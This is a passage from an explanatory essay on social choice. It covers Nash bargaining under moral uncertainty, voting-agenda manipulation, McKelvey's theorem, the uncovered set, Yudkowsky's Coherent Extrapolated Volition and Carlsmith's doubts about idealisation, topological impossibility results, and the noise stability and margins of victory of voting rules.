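If Jenny treats this as one decision and the disagreement point is −10 for each theory, Nash's solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. The gain is 19 for each theory, so the product is 361. This option follows each theory on the issue that matters more according to that theory.

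If she takes the decisions separately, under Nash's solution she should toss a fair coin for each, again with each theory's worst option as the disagreement point. With two options and opposed theories, choosing one option with probability *q* gives one theory a fraction *q* of its possible gain and the other 1 − *q*, and the product of the gains is largest when *q* is one half. The sizes of the possible gains don't affect the result, because the solution doesn't depend on scale. The two coin tosses give each theory an expected value of 0 instead of 9. They also leave a one-in-four chance of killing one person and helping the homeless, which is far worse than the compromise according to both theories.

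Jenny's larger problem joins two separate choices, so this effect differs from that of refinements, which describe the same options in more detail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that the largest possible problem, covering everything a person will ever decide, is the most fundamental but far too complex to use. A practical method should therefore give similar advice for many smaller versions of the problem, and Nash's solution doesn't.

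Adding up utilities avoids the problem if the theories agree that the issues are separate and the scale is the same for both decisions. On the scale in the table, letting two die is 1 worse according to the utilitarian theory and 19 better according to the common-sense theory, whether or not Jenny considers the donation at the same time. But if she applied range normalisation to each decision separately, each would be a tie at 1 to 1. Rescaling within each small decision therefore causes the same problem even without bargaining.

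The philosopher Michael Plant defends bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). He imagines a student with 40 per cent credence in a theory that prioritises reducing existential risk and 60 per cent in one that prioritises relieving poverty. She must choose between a career in AI safety and one in international development, and decide where to donate. If she makes these choices separately, she splits both her career and her money, and half-careers rarely succeed. She may do better to consider them together, specialising in one field and donating much more to the other. Plant thinks this shows that decisions are complicated, but he doesn't see it as an objection in principle, since planning a life is hard even without moral doubts.

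This shows why the student should consider both choices together, but not where she should stop adding choices. Jenny's answers to truly separate questions also depend on how she groups them, unlike those of someone without moral doubts.

Plant's later paper with Kaczmarek and Lloyd gives a fuller answer. They propose that a person's options are the plans that person can decide on at the time. Nobody can settle a whole lifetime's decisions now, but Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should choose the compromise. This is a principled stopping point, but the advice still depends on timing. If Jenny learned about the donation only after deciding whether to kill, she would be back to tossing coins.

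In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one way of adding up scaled values, but in the version published in 2024 they call the question open. A group that uses Nash's solution can reduce the small-worlds problem by bargaining over all its foreseeable decisions together, but it should agree on which decisions to include before anyone works out which grouping favours them.

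## Testing whether the order of steps decides the result

Jenny's best choice in the last section depended on which of her two decisions she faced first. When a group decides in stages, the order can also affect the result, even if nobody learns anything new between stages. Many committees vote on options two at a time, dropping the loser and putting the winner against the next option. In the three-voter cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whoever sets the order of votes can make any of the three options win.

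| First vote | Second vote | Winner if everyone votes sincerely | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| A against C | Winner against B | B | A |

The order of votes decides the result even when voters look ahead, but foresight changes who gains from each order. Sincere voters always elect the option that enters last, while voters who look ahead elect a different one. In the first row, they see that A would lose the second vote to C, while B would win it. Supporting A in the first vote therefore amounts to supporting C, and two of the three voters prefer B to C, so B wins.

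A group can test whether order matters by counting the same ballots in every order. Ten options have more than 1.8 million orders, but the group doesn't need to try them all if people vote sincerely and no pair of options ties. In that case, an option can win in some order exactly when it belongs to the Smith set, the smallest set whose members each beat every option outside it. A majority winner is the only member of that set, so it wins in every order. Nearly all the elections that Calia and colleagues studied had a majority winner, so the order would rarely have mattered in them. A group that has collected full rankings can also avoid voting in sequence with a rule such as ranked pairs, which uses all the head-to-head results at once.

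The order of questions can matter too. On the central bank's board, the majority answers to three questions contradicted one another. If the board takes these questions one at a time and lets earlier answers settle later ones, the last question always gets the answer that most members reject.

### Path independence

Plott (1973) studied a general condition that rules out such effects. A rule is *path independent* if we can split the options into groups, choose from each group, and then choose among the survivors, with the same result as choosing from the full list. If *c*(*S*) is what the rule chooses from a set of options *S*, the condition is:

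*c*(*S* ∪ *T*) = *c*(*c*(*S*) ∪ *c*(*T*)).

Arrow had already used the idea to defend his social ordering condition, which requires a group to have a consistent ranking. In the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, he answered the objection that this treats the group as a person by arguing that a consistent ranking makes the final choice independent of the path to it. If the group always takes the highest-ranked option available, its favourite wins whatever the order of the votes.

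A rule that always names one winner is path independent exactly when it passes the deletion test for every list of options. To see why a path-independent rule passes, suppose it picks x from the full list and y loses. We can set y aside, choose a winner from the rest and put that winner against y. Path independence requires x to win this last contest, so x must also have won among the rest. Removing y therefore does not change the winner. No rule that follows majorities and always names one winner passes the deletion test on every profile, so no such rule is path independent.

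A rule that may return several options can be path independent without ranking them consistently. For example, one such rule keeps every option unless all voters prefer the same alternative to it. In the three-voter cycle, it keeps A, B and C. Arrow's defence therefore supports a weaker requirement than a full ranking, although a group that needs a single option must still choose among those that remain.

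### McKelvey's theorem

An organiser has much more control over the result when the options vary continuously on several issues, such as the sizes of two budgets. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. He proved that if every point loses to some other point, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any two points under the much weaker assumptions that voters' utilities are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

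The theorem applies to most profiles because an unbeaten point is rare in two dimensions. Black proved that when the options lie along a single line, the median voter's favourite is always unbeaten. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain the rarity in two dimensions with *median lines*, which have at most half of the ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, a point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. Median lines run in every direction, and they all meet at one point only if the voters happen to be balanced around it.

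In this example, three council members must set budgets for parks and roads, in millions. Member 1 wants 40 for each. Member 2 wants 60 for parks and 40 for roads, and member 3 wants 40 for parks and 60 for roads. Each member judges a budget by its straight-line distance from their ideal. The current budget is 46 for parks and 46 for roads.

| Vote | New proposal: parks, roads | Members who prefer it to the previous budget |
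|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53, 53 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 53, 28 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 28, 28 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 71, 71 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 71, 10 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 10, 10 | 1 and 3 |

In the second vote, members 1 and 2 both want to spend 40 on roads. The proposal moves spending on roads from 13 above that amount to 12 below it, so both gain slightly, while member 3 loses a lot. The other proposals work the same way: each is nearly the mirror image of the previous budget across the line joining two members' ideal points, but slightly closer to that line. After six votes, the council has cut each item to 10, although all three members prefer the budget it started with.

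### Rules that limit the organiser

The organiser in this example had a great deal of freedom. Feld and colleagues note that the organiser must know everyone's preferences, and that members must vote sincerely and act on very small gains. The organiser must also be free to introduce each proposal after seeing the last result, and to make as many proposals as necessary.

Feld and colleagues use the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line, to measure how far such an organiser can go. If its radius is *r*, each vote can move the result at most 2*r* further from the circle's centre. In the council's case *r* is about 5.9 and the starting budget is almost at the centre, so reaching 10 for each budget takes at least five votes. If the members' ideal points had given a radius of 1, the same distance would have taken at least 26 votes.

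Ordinary rules of procedure restrict the organiser further:

- If the status quo must enter the last vote, the final result has to beat it directly. The council could then never end up with 10 for each.
- If the organiser must announce the whole agenda in advance and members look ahead, the result can lie at most 4*r* further from the centre than the status quo. For the council, that is about 23 units, while 10 for each lies about 51 units away.
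- If each proposal must stay close to the current budget, moving outward becomes slow. Feld and colleagues work out a case with a yolk of radius 1 and changes of at most 6 units. From a point 30 units out, one vote can gain only 0.2 units of distance, compared with up to 2 if there were no limit.

Another remedy is to vote on one issue at a time. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that committees with separate responsibilities can produce stable results this way. If the council votes on parks and roads separately, the median member decides each, and each gets 40 in either order. But the result then depends on how the issues are divided. If the council votes instead on total spending and on the gap between the two budgets, the medians are 100 and 0, so each budget gets 50. Members 2 and 3 prefer this to 40 for each.

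These rules are useful, but they don't fully solve the problem McKelvey identified. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) points out that a legislature usually chooses its own procedures by majority vote. Disputes about the result can therefore become disputes about the rules.

### The uncovered set

Majority rule itself may also limit which options can win. In 1980 the political scientist Nicholas Miller defined option A as *covering* option B if A beats B and everything that B beats. The *uncovered set* contains the options that no other option covers. If A is in this set, then for every other option B, A either beats B or beats some option that beats B.

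Choosing only from the uncovered set excludes the worst result in the moderator's example from the first section, where the group chose D although all three voters preferred B. D beats only C, while B beats both C and D, so B covers D. Miller showed that if voters look ahead, the usual two-at-a-time procedure always ends in the uncovered set, and that this set never contains an option that everyone considers worse than another. But in the three-voter cycle all three options are uncovered, so the order can still decide which one wins.

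Bianco and colleagues tested whether real groups stay within the set. They re-examined 15 committees from a 1978 experiment by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott and found that 12 had chosen a point inside the set. They then ran 103 sessions of their own, paying each participant less the further the result lay from their assigned ideal point. A randomly chosen participant made a proposal, and the group accepted or rejected it by majority and then voted on whether to stop.

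| Group and setting | Sessions | Result inside the uncovered set | Inside or very close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, large uncovered set | 28 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 5 people, small uncovered set | 28 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| 35 people, first arrangement | 25 | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| 35 people, second arrangement | 22 | 45.5% | 59.1% |

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the uncovered set there took up about 64 per cent of the *Pareto set* (the points on the Pareto frontier). The second row is stronger evidence, because the uncovered set took up only 18 per cent of the Pareto set and still contained most of the results. Across all 103 sessions, 65 results fell inside the uncovered set and another 13 were very close to it. Most groups therefore ended up in or near the set rather than just anywhere an organiser might have led them, but about a quarter ended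 up clearly outside it.

*The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, by Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, reports that groups also kept overturning earlier decisions within the uncovered set. Self-interest and foresight may not fully explain where the groups stopped. The University of Cologne's *New article in Journal of Experimental Political Science* describes experiments that varied the fairness of the available results while keeping the uncovered set in the same place. The article argues that concern for others also affects what majorities choose.

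A designer can still use the size of the uncovered set to estimate how much the order of votes could change the result. Israel added a separate ballot for prime minister in 1996, partly to strengthen the larger and more moderate parties. Bianco and colleagues estimate that parliament's uncovered set was a single point before the reform, because the Labor party's position could beat any other in a majority vote. After the reform, smaller parties gained seats and the set grew, although voters' positions had hardly changed. Parliament later restored the old system.

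### Idealising preferences as well as combining them

Some procedures first *idealise* people's preferences, which means working out what people would want under better conditions, for example if they knew more. This adds steps, and their order may also matter.

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It suggests that an extremely powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI would then act on the wishes that agree. In the terms used here, the input is a model of each person's mind, and the output is a decision about what the AI should do.

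In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. Few people would object to idealising his request that far. Harder cases require the AI to predict how Fred would respond to years of learning and argument, and Yudkowsky describes three ways this prediction can become unreliable.

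*Spread* is how unpredictable the idealised preference is. Fred may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can predict. *Muddle* is how far the preference contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the idealised preference to Fred as he is now.

Path dependence is one source of spread. Suppose Fred would accept one moral theory if he heard the arguments for it first, and a rival theory if he heard the same arguments in the reverse order. Both future Freds know the same facts, so more information doesn't tell us which to follow.

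Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead the whole procedure to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. The programmers' choices, or even a bird chirping outside their window, could affect which endpoint humanity reaches. He doesn't mind this as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

This amounts to accepting a high flip frequency because the flip loss is small. That is reasonable if people at each endpoint would also think well of the others. But if one endpoint scores 100 by its own standard and 5 by another's, the bird matters enormously to somebody. We can't tell which case we are in just from knowing that people at each endpoint approve of their own.

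### Yudkowsky's safeguards

The first safeguard is to act only where idealised preferences agree. Yudkowsky gives agreement more weight when people feel strongly and their views are settled, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a muddled, minor one held by 60 per cent. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of an AI that stops anything from killing everyone but doesn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings.

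The second safeguard requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake.

When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question pending rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

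Together these rules should prevent many arbitrary results, since an AI that does nothing on a disputed question can't settle it by accident. But the order of steps can still matter even when almost everyone agrees. Imagine 100 people and 100 options arranged in a circle, with each person starting their ranking at a different option and going round in the same direction. For every pair of neighbouring options, 99 people prefer the first to the second. An AI that acted on these preferences one at a time could go all the way round and return to where it started. To avoid this, it would have to check that the preferences are consistent with each other before acting on any of them.

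Two days after writing the first version, Yudkowsky demoted the rules about agreement and influence because he had decided that they described a pleasant society more than a necessary starting point. A procedure that required broad agreement for every change might make its own mistakes too hard to correct, so he wanted humanity's combined volition to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. This makes the starting point less permanent, but it adds another step whose outcome may depend on the starting point.

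The programmers can also introduce path dependence by revising their definitions and trying again. Arbital suggests that if idealised preferences agree on nothing, the programmers have probably defined them badly and should rethink. It also warns against making a dozen attempts, because the first version to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. The programmers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how many definitions to try and reporting every result.

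### Is there a correct way to idealise someone?

Yudkowsky's reply assumes that some ways of idealising people are at least satisfactory. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anything singles these out. He discusses the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after being idealised. On this view, there is no independent truth about value for the idealised person to get wrong, so we can't pick the right way of idealising them by asking which one leads to the truth.

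Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic, yet regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Before reading it, she may regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had helped her see the truth. What she ends up valuing depends on whether a proper idealisation includes reading the book, and in either case she approves of the process that led to her values.

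More information may not settle the matter. In another example, Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light for reasons no human could follow. This being insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has just become alien to him.

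He considers three ways to choose the procedure and finds problems with each. We could choose it without consulting the person's attitudes, but it is unclear what would then give it authority. We could use their present attitudes, but these may be too confused to settle the choice. Or we could use their idealised attitudes, but we can't identify those until we have chosen a procedure. Yudkowsky's proposal relies partly on the last two, since it would extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish.

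Carlsmith concludes that people can decide how much authority to give each hypothetical self, but that no hypothetical self can make that decision for them. This is a serious objection to treating one idealisation as the correct answer. It is a weaker objection to limited uses of the method, such as giving Fred box B, because almost any procedure would conclude that he wants the box with the diamond. A designer can look for such cases by presenting the same facts and arguments in several orders and relying only on the conclusions that hold in all of them.

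### Whether to combine or idealise first

The discussion post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues for combining people's preferences before idealising them, because this would preserve what people share now. A Marxist, a libertarian and a religious fundamentalist may treat their neighbours in much the same way, yet each one's ideal universe could be hell for the other two. If idealisation makes people more like their ideals, their preferences may diverge, and the AI will find less agreement the further it idealises them.

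One reply in the same discussion suggests instead that people who know more may become better at compromise, so idealising first could make agreement easier. Another suggests that idealisation should mostly concern concrete situations that people would live through. For example, a fundamentalist who had lived in the world he wanted might stop wanting it.

The order of idealising and combining preferences can change the result. Suppose two people will adopt only plans that both support. One supports a sea wall, and the other opposes it because she wrongly believes that the sea is falling. Both support keeping Sunday as a day of rest, but one of them would give it up on reflection. If they idealise first, they build the wall and have no shared plan for Sunday. If they combine first, they keep the day of rest and have no shared plan for a wall.

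The disagreement about the wall is easy to resolve. If both people want to avoid floods, they can combine their goals first, correct the facts afterwards, and still build it. The disagreement about Sunday is harder because reflection would change one person's values. If the pair's views are combined first, reflection must then be applied to the shared view, which isn't a person whose reactions the AI could predict. Somebody would have to decide whose reactions to use, and that would bring the disagreement back.

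Idealising first avoids this difficulty but leaves open how to combine the results. Arbital describes a danger that Thomas Cederborg identified in a proposal to let people's representatives bargain. Suppose that if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose also that 1 per cent of people want to make everyone else suffer, and that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the best outcome is worth 1, failure to agree would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, which is worse than getting nothing. The malicious 1 per cent could therefore demand control of all resources in return for doing no harm.

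Yudkowsky gives a different reason for starting with a combined decision, namely that it would be easier to undo. A group that begins by deciding together can later let each person go their own way. If the AI instead began by giving each person whatever their idealised self wanted, people would later have no shared procedure for changing the rules for dealing with one another.

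## Testing how far small errors in the input move the result

Every large count contains mistakes. Machines misread marks, clerks lose ballots, and hurried voters put two names in the wrong order. The designer of a voting rule can't require that such errors never change the result, because a single vote ought to matter when the count is 50 to 49.

Any rule that picks a winner from a finite list must sometimes switch winners after a small change in the input, unless it always picks the same option. Suppose 101 voters all prefer A, then change to B one at a time. If the rule elects A at the start and B at the end, one voter's change must switch the winner. Letting voters give finely graded scores doesn't prevent this, because the winner still has to change all at once. It is therefore more useful to ask how often real inputs lie near a switch and how much harm a changed winner would do there.

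### Two people choosing a direction

A rule might avoid sudden switches if its results could also vary smoothly. Suppose two council members each name the direction in which they want to change the budgets for parks and roads. Zero degrees means more money for parks, 90 means more for roads, 180 means less for parks, and 270 means less for roads. The rule takes the midpoint of the shorter arc between the two directions.

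If the members choose 0 and 179 degrees, the result is 89.5, which means more money for roads. If the second member moves to 181, the shorter arc runs the other way round the circle, and the result is 270.5, which means a cut to roads. Changing one person's input by two degrees almost reverses the result.

No cleverer rule avoids this problem. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, began a line of work showing that anonymity conflicts with two other conditions taken together:

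- *Continuity*: small enough changes in people's preferences change the group's preference only slightly.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone has the same preference, the group has it too.

*Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity* (Chichilnisky, 1982) states that the conflict remains even if all preferences are linear, meaning that each person wants to move in one fixed direction wherever the group starts. The council members' preferences are linear, and a short argument proves the conflict for them.

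1. Keep member 2's direction still while member 1's turns once round the circle. By continuity, the result moves without jumping and ends where it began. It therefore makes a whole number of turns, *d*, which may be zero or negative.
2. By anonymity, the result also makes *d* turns if member 2 turns once while member 1 stays still. If one member turns and then the other, it makes 2*d* turns.
3. Now let both members turn together, always pointing the same way. We can gradually transform the movements in step 2 into this one. A whole number can't change gradually, so the result still makes 2*d* turns. But unanimity requires it to make exactly one turn with them, and no whole number satisfies 2*d* = 1.

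Any two of the three conditions are easy to satisfy together. A rule that copies member 1 violates only anonymity, a rule that always chooses 0 degrees violates only unanimity, and the midpoint rule violates only continuity.

The jump in the midpoint rule may matter very little to the members. Suppose each member values a step in their own direction at 1, a step the opposite way at −1, and a step at right angles at 0. If they choose 0 and 179 degrees, a result of 89.5 degrees is worth about 0.017 to them in total, and a result of 270.5 degrees about −0.017. Two members who agreed could have had a total of 2. Both members care almost entirely about parks, so neither minds much what happens to roads, though people who drive to work may mind a great deal.

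### Which preferences allow a smooth rule

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1983) proved that a rule can meet all three conditions exactly when the space of possible preferences is *contractible*, meaning that we can gradually shrink the whole space to a single point without tearing it. A full circle isn't contractible, but a quarter circle is. If both members want more money for both budgets, their directions lie between 0 and 90 degrees, and the rule can average the angles.

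*On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger 2002) proves that a connected space must be contractible if a suitable rule exists for even one group size above one. The theorem assumes that the space consists of finitely many simple pieces, up to stretching and bending. Without that assumption, some spaces that aren't contractible also allow such rules.

Preferences with a single peak can be much easier to combine. *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* constructs rules for three contractible spaces of such preferences. The council could therefore ask each member for an ideal budget instead of a direction, then average the answers. If one member wants 10 million more for parks and the other wants 10 million less, the parks budget stays the same, and a small change in either answer moves it only slightly. However, members can shift the average by exaggerating.

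The council could also allow "no change" as a result. It would then treat each direction as an arrow of length 1 and average the arrows. Directions of 0 and 179 degrees give a very short arrow towards more road spending, while 0 and 181 degrees give a very short arrow the other way. As the second direction moves from 179 to 181 degrees, the average passes smoothly through zero. This solves the problem only if the council can accept a very small change or none.

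The same obstacle can arise with rankings. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) proves a similar necessary condition for finite lists of options, replacing continuity with a requirement called face-monotonicity. For example, if voters may tie two of three options but not all three, there are 12 possible rankings. Linking neighbouring rankings, such as "A, then B, then C" and "A, then B and C tied", forms a ring, so no rule can meet the three conditions. Allowing a complete tie fills in the ring and removes this obstacle.

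### How often random errors flip a majority

With two options, we can calculate how often errors change the winner. Suppose a large electorate votes at random, each person being equally likely to choose A or B, and a machine misrecords each vote with probability *e*. Mossel (2021), in *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation*, gives a formula from which the chance of a flip is

arccos(1 − 2*e*)/π.

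If *e* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 6.4 per cent.

The chance of a flip is this high because random voting produces very close elections. With a million voters, the winner's lead is typically around 1,000 votes. The machine misrecords about 10,000 votes, but errors in each direction mostly cancel out and typically shift the lead by about 200. The result flips when the lead is small enough for such a shift to reverse it. With 100 million voters, the typical lead and the typical shift are both ten times larger, so the chance of a flip stays the same.

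For small *e*, the formula is close to 2√*e*/π. Dividing the error rate by four therefore only halves the chance of a flip.

Suppose voters belong to many large districts of equal size. Each district elects A or B by majority, and a majority of districts decides the overall winner. Errors flip 6.4 per cent of districts, and using that as the error rate in the formula gives about a 16 per cent chance that the overall winner flips. Each further tier makes the result less stable.

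| Number of tiers | Chance that 1 per cent errors flip the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 34% |

*Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2020) compares a single majority vote with a simplified American electoral college of 51 equal states. When errors in the votes are very rare, they are about 5.7 times as likely to change the electoral college result as the majority result. In simulations using the states' real sizes, the ratio is more than 4. The ratio is smaller at higher error rates, and is about 2.5 at 1 per cent, based on the figures in the table.

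### The most and least stable rules

The *noise stability* of a rule measures how likely its result is to stay the same despite random errors in the votes. Dictatorship is more stable than majority rule, because its result flips only when the machine misrecords the dictator's vote, which happens 1 per cent of the time. Mossel reports that dictatorship is the most stable of all *balanced* rules, those that give each option an equal chance when people vote at random. A rule that always elects A is even more stable, but it isn't balanced.

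Researchers exclude dictators by limiting each voter's *influence*, the chance that changing that person's vote alters the result when everyone else votes at random. In a majority vote among 100 million people, each voter's influence is about 1 in 12,500. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (2008) that if all influences are small, no balanced rule for two options is noticeably more stable than majority rule. According to *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012), the only such rules that come close to majority rule's stability are nearly identical to weighted majorities.

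Majority rule also does well against deliberate interference. Suppose an odd number of people vote, and an attacker can then change a fixed number of the votes. Heilman shows that, among balanced rules, majority rule minimises the number of voting patterns in which the attacker can change the winner.

At the other extreme, *Noise sensitivity and chaos in social choice theory* (Kalai, 2010) identifies chaotic rules, under which the new result is almost independent of the old one when a small fraction of voters change their preferences at random. Majority votes with many tiers can behave this way. As the table suggests, each tier brings the chance of a flip closer to 50 per cent, the same chance as in a completely new election.

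Kalai also connected stability with majority cycles. Suppose people rank three options at random, and the group decides each pair using the same rule, which treats the two options alike. If *F* is the chance that misrecording a third of the votes flips a two-option result, the chance of a cycle is 1.5*F* − 0.5. For majority rule in a large electorate, *F* is about 39 per cent and the chance of a cycle is 8.8 per cent. For a chaotic rule, these figures are about 50 and 25 per cent. A rule that is less sensitive to errors therefore produces fewer cycles. By the theorem of Mossel and colleagues, no balanced rule with small influences can bring the chance of a cycle noticeably below 8.8 per cent.

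### Why random voting is a poor model of elections

Heilman calls it unrealistic to assume that voters choose by coin toss, and notes that friends often share opinions and read the same news. Most elections also have much larger leads than random voting would produce.

Suppose 51 per cent of a million voters prefer A, giving A a lead of 20,000. If a machine misrecords 1 per cent of votes at random, the lead falls to about 19,600, give or take 200, so A is practically certain to win. The 6.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to an election like this one.

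Real errors may also not be independent. If the machine misrecords the same number of votes but every error turns a vote for A into one for B, A's whole lead disappears. A designer should therefore worry more about a small fault that favours one side than about a larger number of random errors.

The comparison between one and two tiers can also be made with real elections, not just random voting. Heilman lists 19 American presidential elections in which relatively few changed votes could have altered the result. Changing 12,791 votes in Ohio and Mississippi would have altered the 1976 result, although the winner led by about 1.7 million votes nationally. A single national count would have required about 850,000 changes. In 2000, changing 269 votes in Florida would have been enough to alter the result.

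A fault or fraud confined to one district can change only that district's result, however many votes it affects. The random model leaves out this advantage of districts.

### With more than two options, the kind of error matters

Stability is harder to study when there are more options. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) simulated elections in which voters ranked the options at random and a small share of ballots were then replaced with new random rankings. The table shows how often the winner changed when 2 per cent of ballots were replaced. With two options, this is equivalent to misrecording 1 per cent of votes, because half of the replacements match the original vote.

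| Rule | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| Borda count | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 10.6% | 14.4% |
| Ranked pairs | 12.6% | not reported |
| Copeland's rule | 13.9% | 18.5% |

Copeland's rule probably does badly partly because of ties. With three options, every majority cycle is a three-way tie under this rule. If a fresh random draw breaks each tie, about 6 per cent of results will change even without errors in the input.

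Researchers have conjectured that plurality is the most stable balanced rule when no voter has much influence. In *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*, Heilman (2026) proved this for three options when at least 60 per cent of votes are redrawn at random. That is far more error than any real count should contain, so the proof doesn't settle which rule best withstands small errors.

A different kind of error reverses the ranking of the rules by robustness. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates, then randomly swapped neighbouring candidates on the ballots. Copeland's rule generally gave the most robust winners, followed by the Borda count. Winners under instant-runoff voting were less robust, and those under plurality were the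 least robust.

Swapping the top two candidates on a ballot moves a whole vote under plurality, but only one of the nine points that a first place earns under the Borda count. The Borda count loses much of this advantage when the whole ballot is replaced. A designer should therefore find out what errors are likely before choosing a rule for its stability. Swaps are a reasonable model of voters who hesitate between similar candidates, while replaced ballots are closer to the errors of a faulty voting machine.

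### The margin of victory

The *margin of victory* measures how sensitive a single election's result is to errors, without a model of how people vote. It is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter the winner. Under plurality, this is half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded up if necessary, assuming a tie may go against the winner.

Instant-runoff voting is more complicated because a small change in an early round can affect who reaches the last one. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) uses this example.

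| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, C, B, D |
| 21 | B, C, A, D |
| 10 | C, A, B, D |
| 10 | C, A, D |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |

D drops out first and C second, and A then beats B by 60 to 26. Changing the result of this last round would take 17 ballots. But if three of D's five supporters rank C second instead of B, then B and C tie with 23 votes each after D drops out. If the tie-break eliminates B, C beats A by 46 to 40. The margin of victory is therefore 3 ballots.

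We could find the margin by working out how many changes each possible order of elimination would require, but the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of candidates. Blom and colleagues work backwards from the last candidates left, discarding whole groups of orders at once. In the example, B can win only if A drops out before B. A has 40 first places, while B ranks above A on 26 ballots. Each changed ballot can close this gap of 14 by at most two, so B needs at least 7 changes. Once we know that C can win with 3, we can ignore every order in which B wins.

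This method took about five seconds at most for each of 29 American instant-runoff elections held between 2007 and 2014. In 26 of them, the margin of victory was the same as the margin in the last round. The table shows the other three.

| Election | Ballots | Last-round margin | Margin of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 312,771 | 3,650 | 1,111 |
| Oakland council, District 3, 2012 | 26,761 | 684 | 386 |
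| Aspen city council, 2009 | 2,544 | 162 | 35 |

Most of these elections weren't close to having a different winner. Four of the 29 had margins below 1 per cent of the ballots, and the smallest, in Pierce County, was 0.36 per cent. In San Francisco's 2007 election for mayor, changing the winner would have required changing about a third of the ballots.

The exceptions matter because many places order a recount only when the last round is close, a rule that could miss these cases. In the New South Wales seat of Balmain in 2011, the Greens beat the Liberals by 2,477 votes in the last round, so changing 1,239 ballots would have reversed that result. But the Greens had finished only 775 votes ahead of Labor in the round before, so changing 388 ballots could have altered the winner.

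Two small errors of nearly equal size could each have changed the winner of Alaska's 2022 special election, but to different candidates. On the ballots for the three main candidates, moving 2,582 first choices from Palin to Begich would have tied them, and Begich would have won if Palin had then been eliminated. Moving 2,617 votes from Peltola to Palin in the last round would have elected Palin.

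Blom and colleagues also adapt their method to lost or illegally cast ballots. If officials lose 200 ballots and changing the winner would take at least 500 extra ballots, the result is safe. If some voters voted twice, we instead ask how many ballots we would have to remove to change the winner. This removal test is also useful for AI leaderboards, some of which change when a few votes are dropped.

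Exact margins are even harder to find for the single transferable vote, which fills several seats. *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) concerns lower bounds instead. A lower bound that exceeds the number of doubtful ballots is enough to confirm a result.

### How likely the winner is to survive

The margin of victory measures only the worst case. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate this limitation with two plurality elections that A wins by 50 to 49, giving a margin of one ballot in both. In the first, all of A's supporters rank B second and B's supporters rank A last, so a single voter who hesitates between A and B could easily change the winner. In the second, A's supporters rank B last and B's supporters rank A second. A's victory is much safer here, because A's supporters would have to change their minds completely to vote for B, while B's supporters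 could easily switch to A.

Boehmer and colleagues estimate how likely the winner is to still win after random swaps in the ballots. They recount many slightly altered copies of the ballots, gradually increasing the number of swaps until the original winner wins less than half the time. The more swaps this takes, the more robust the winner is.

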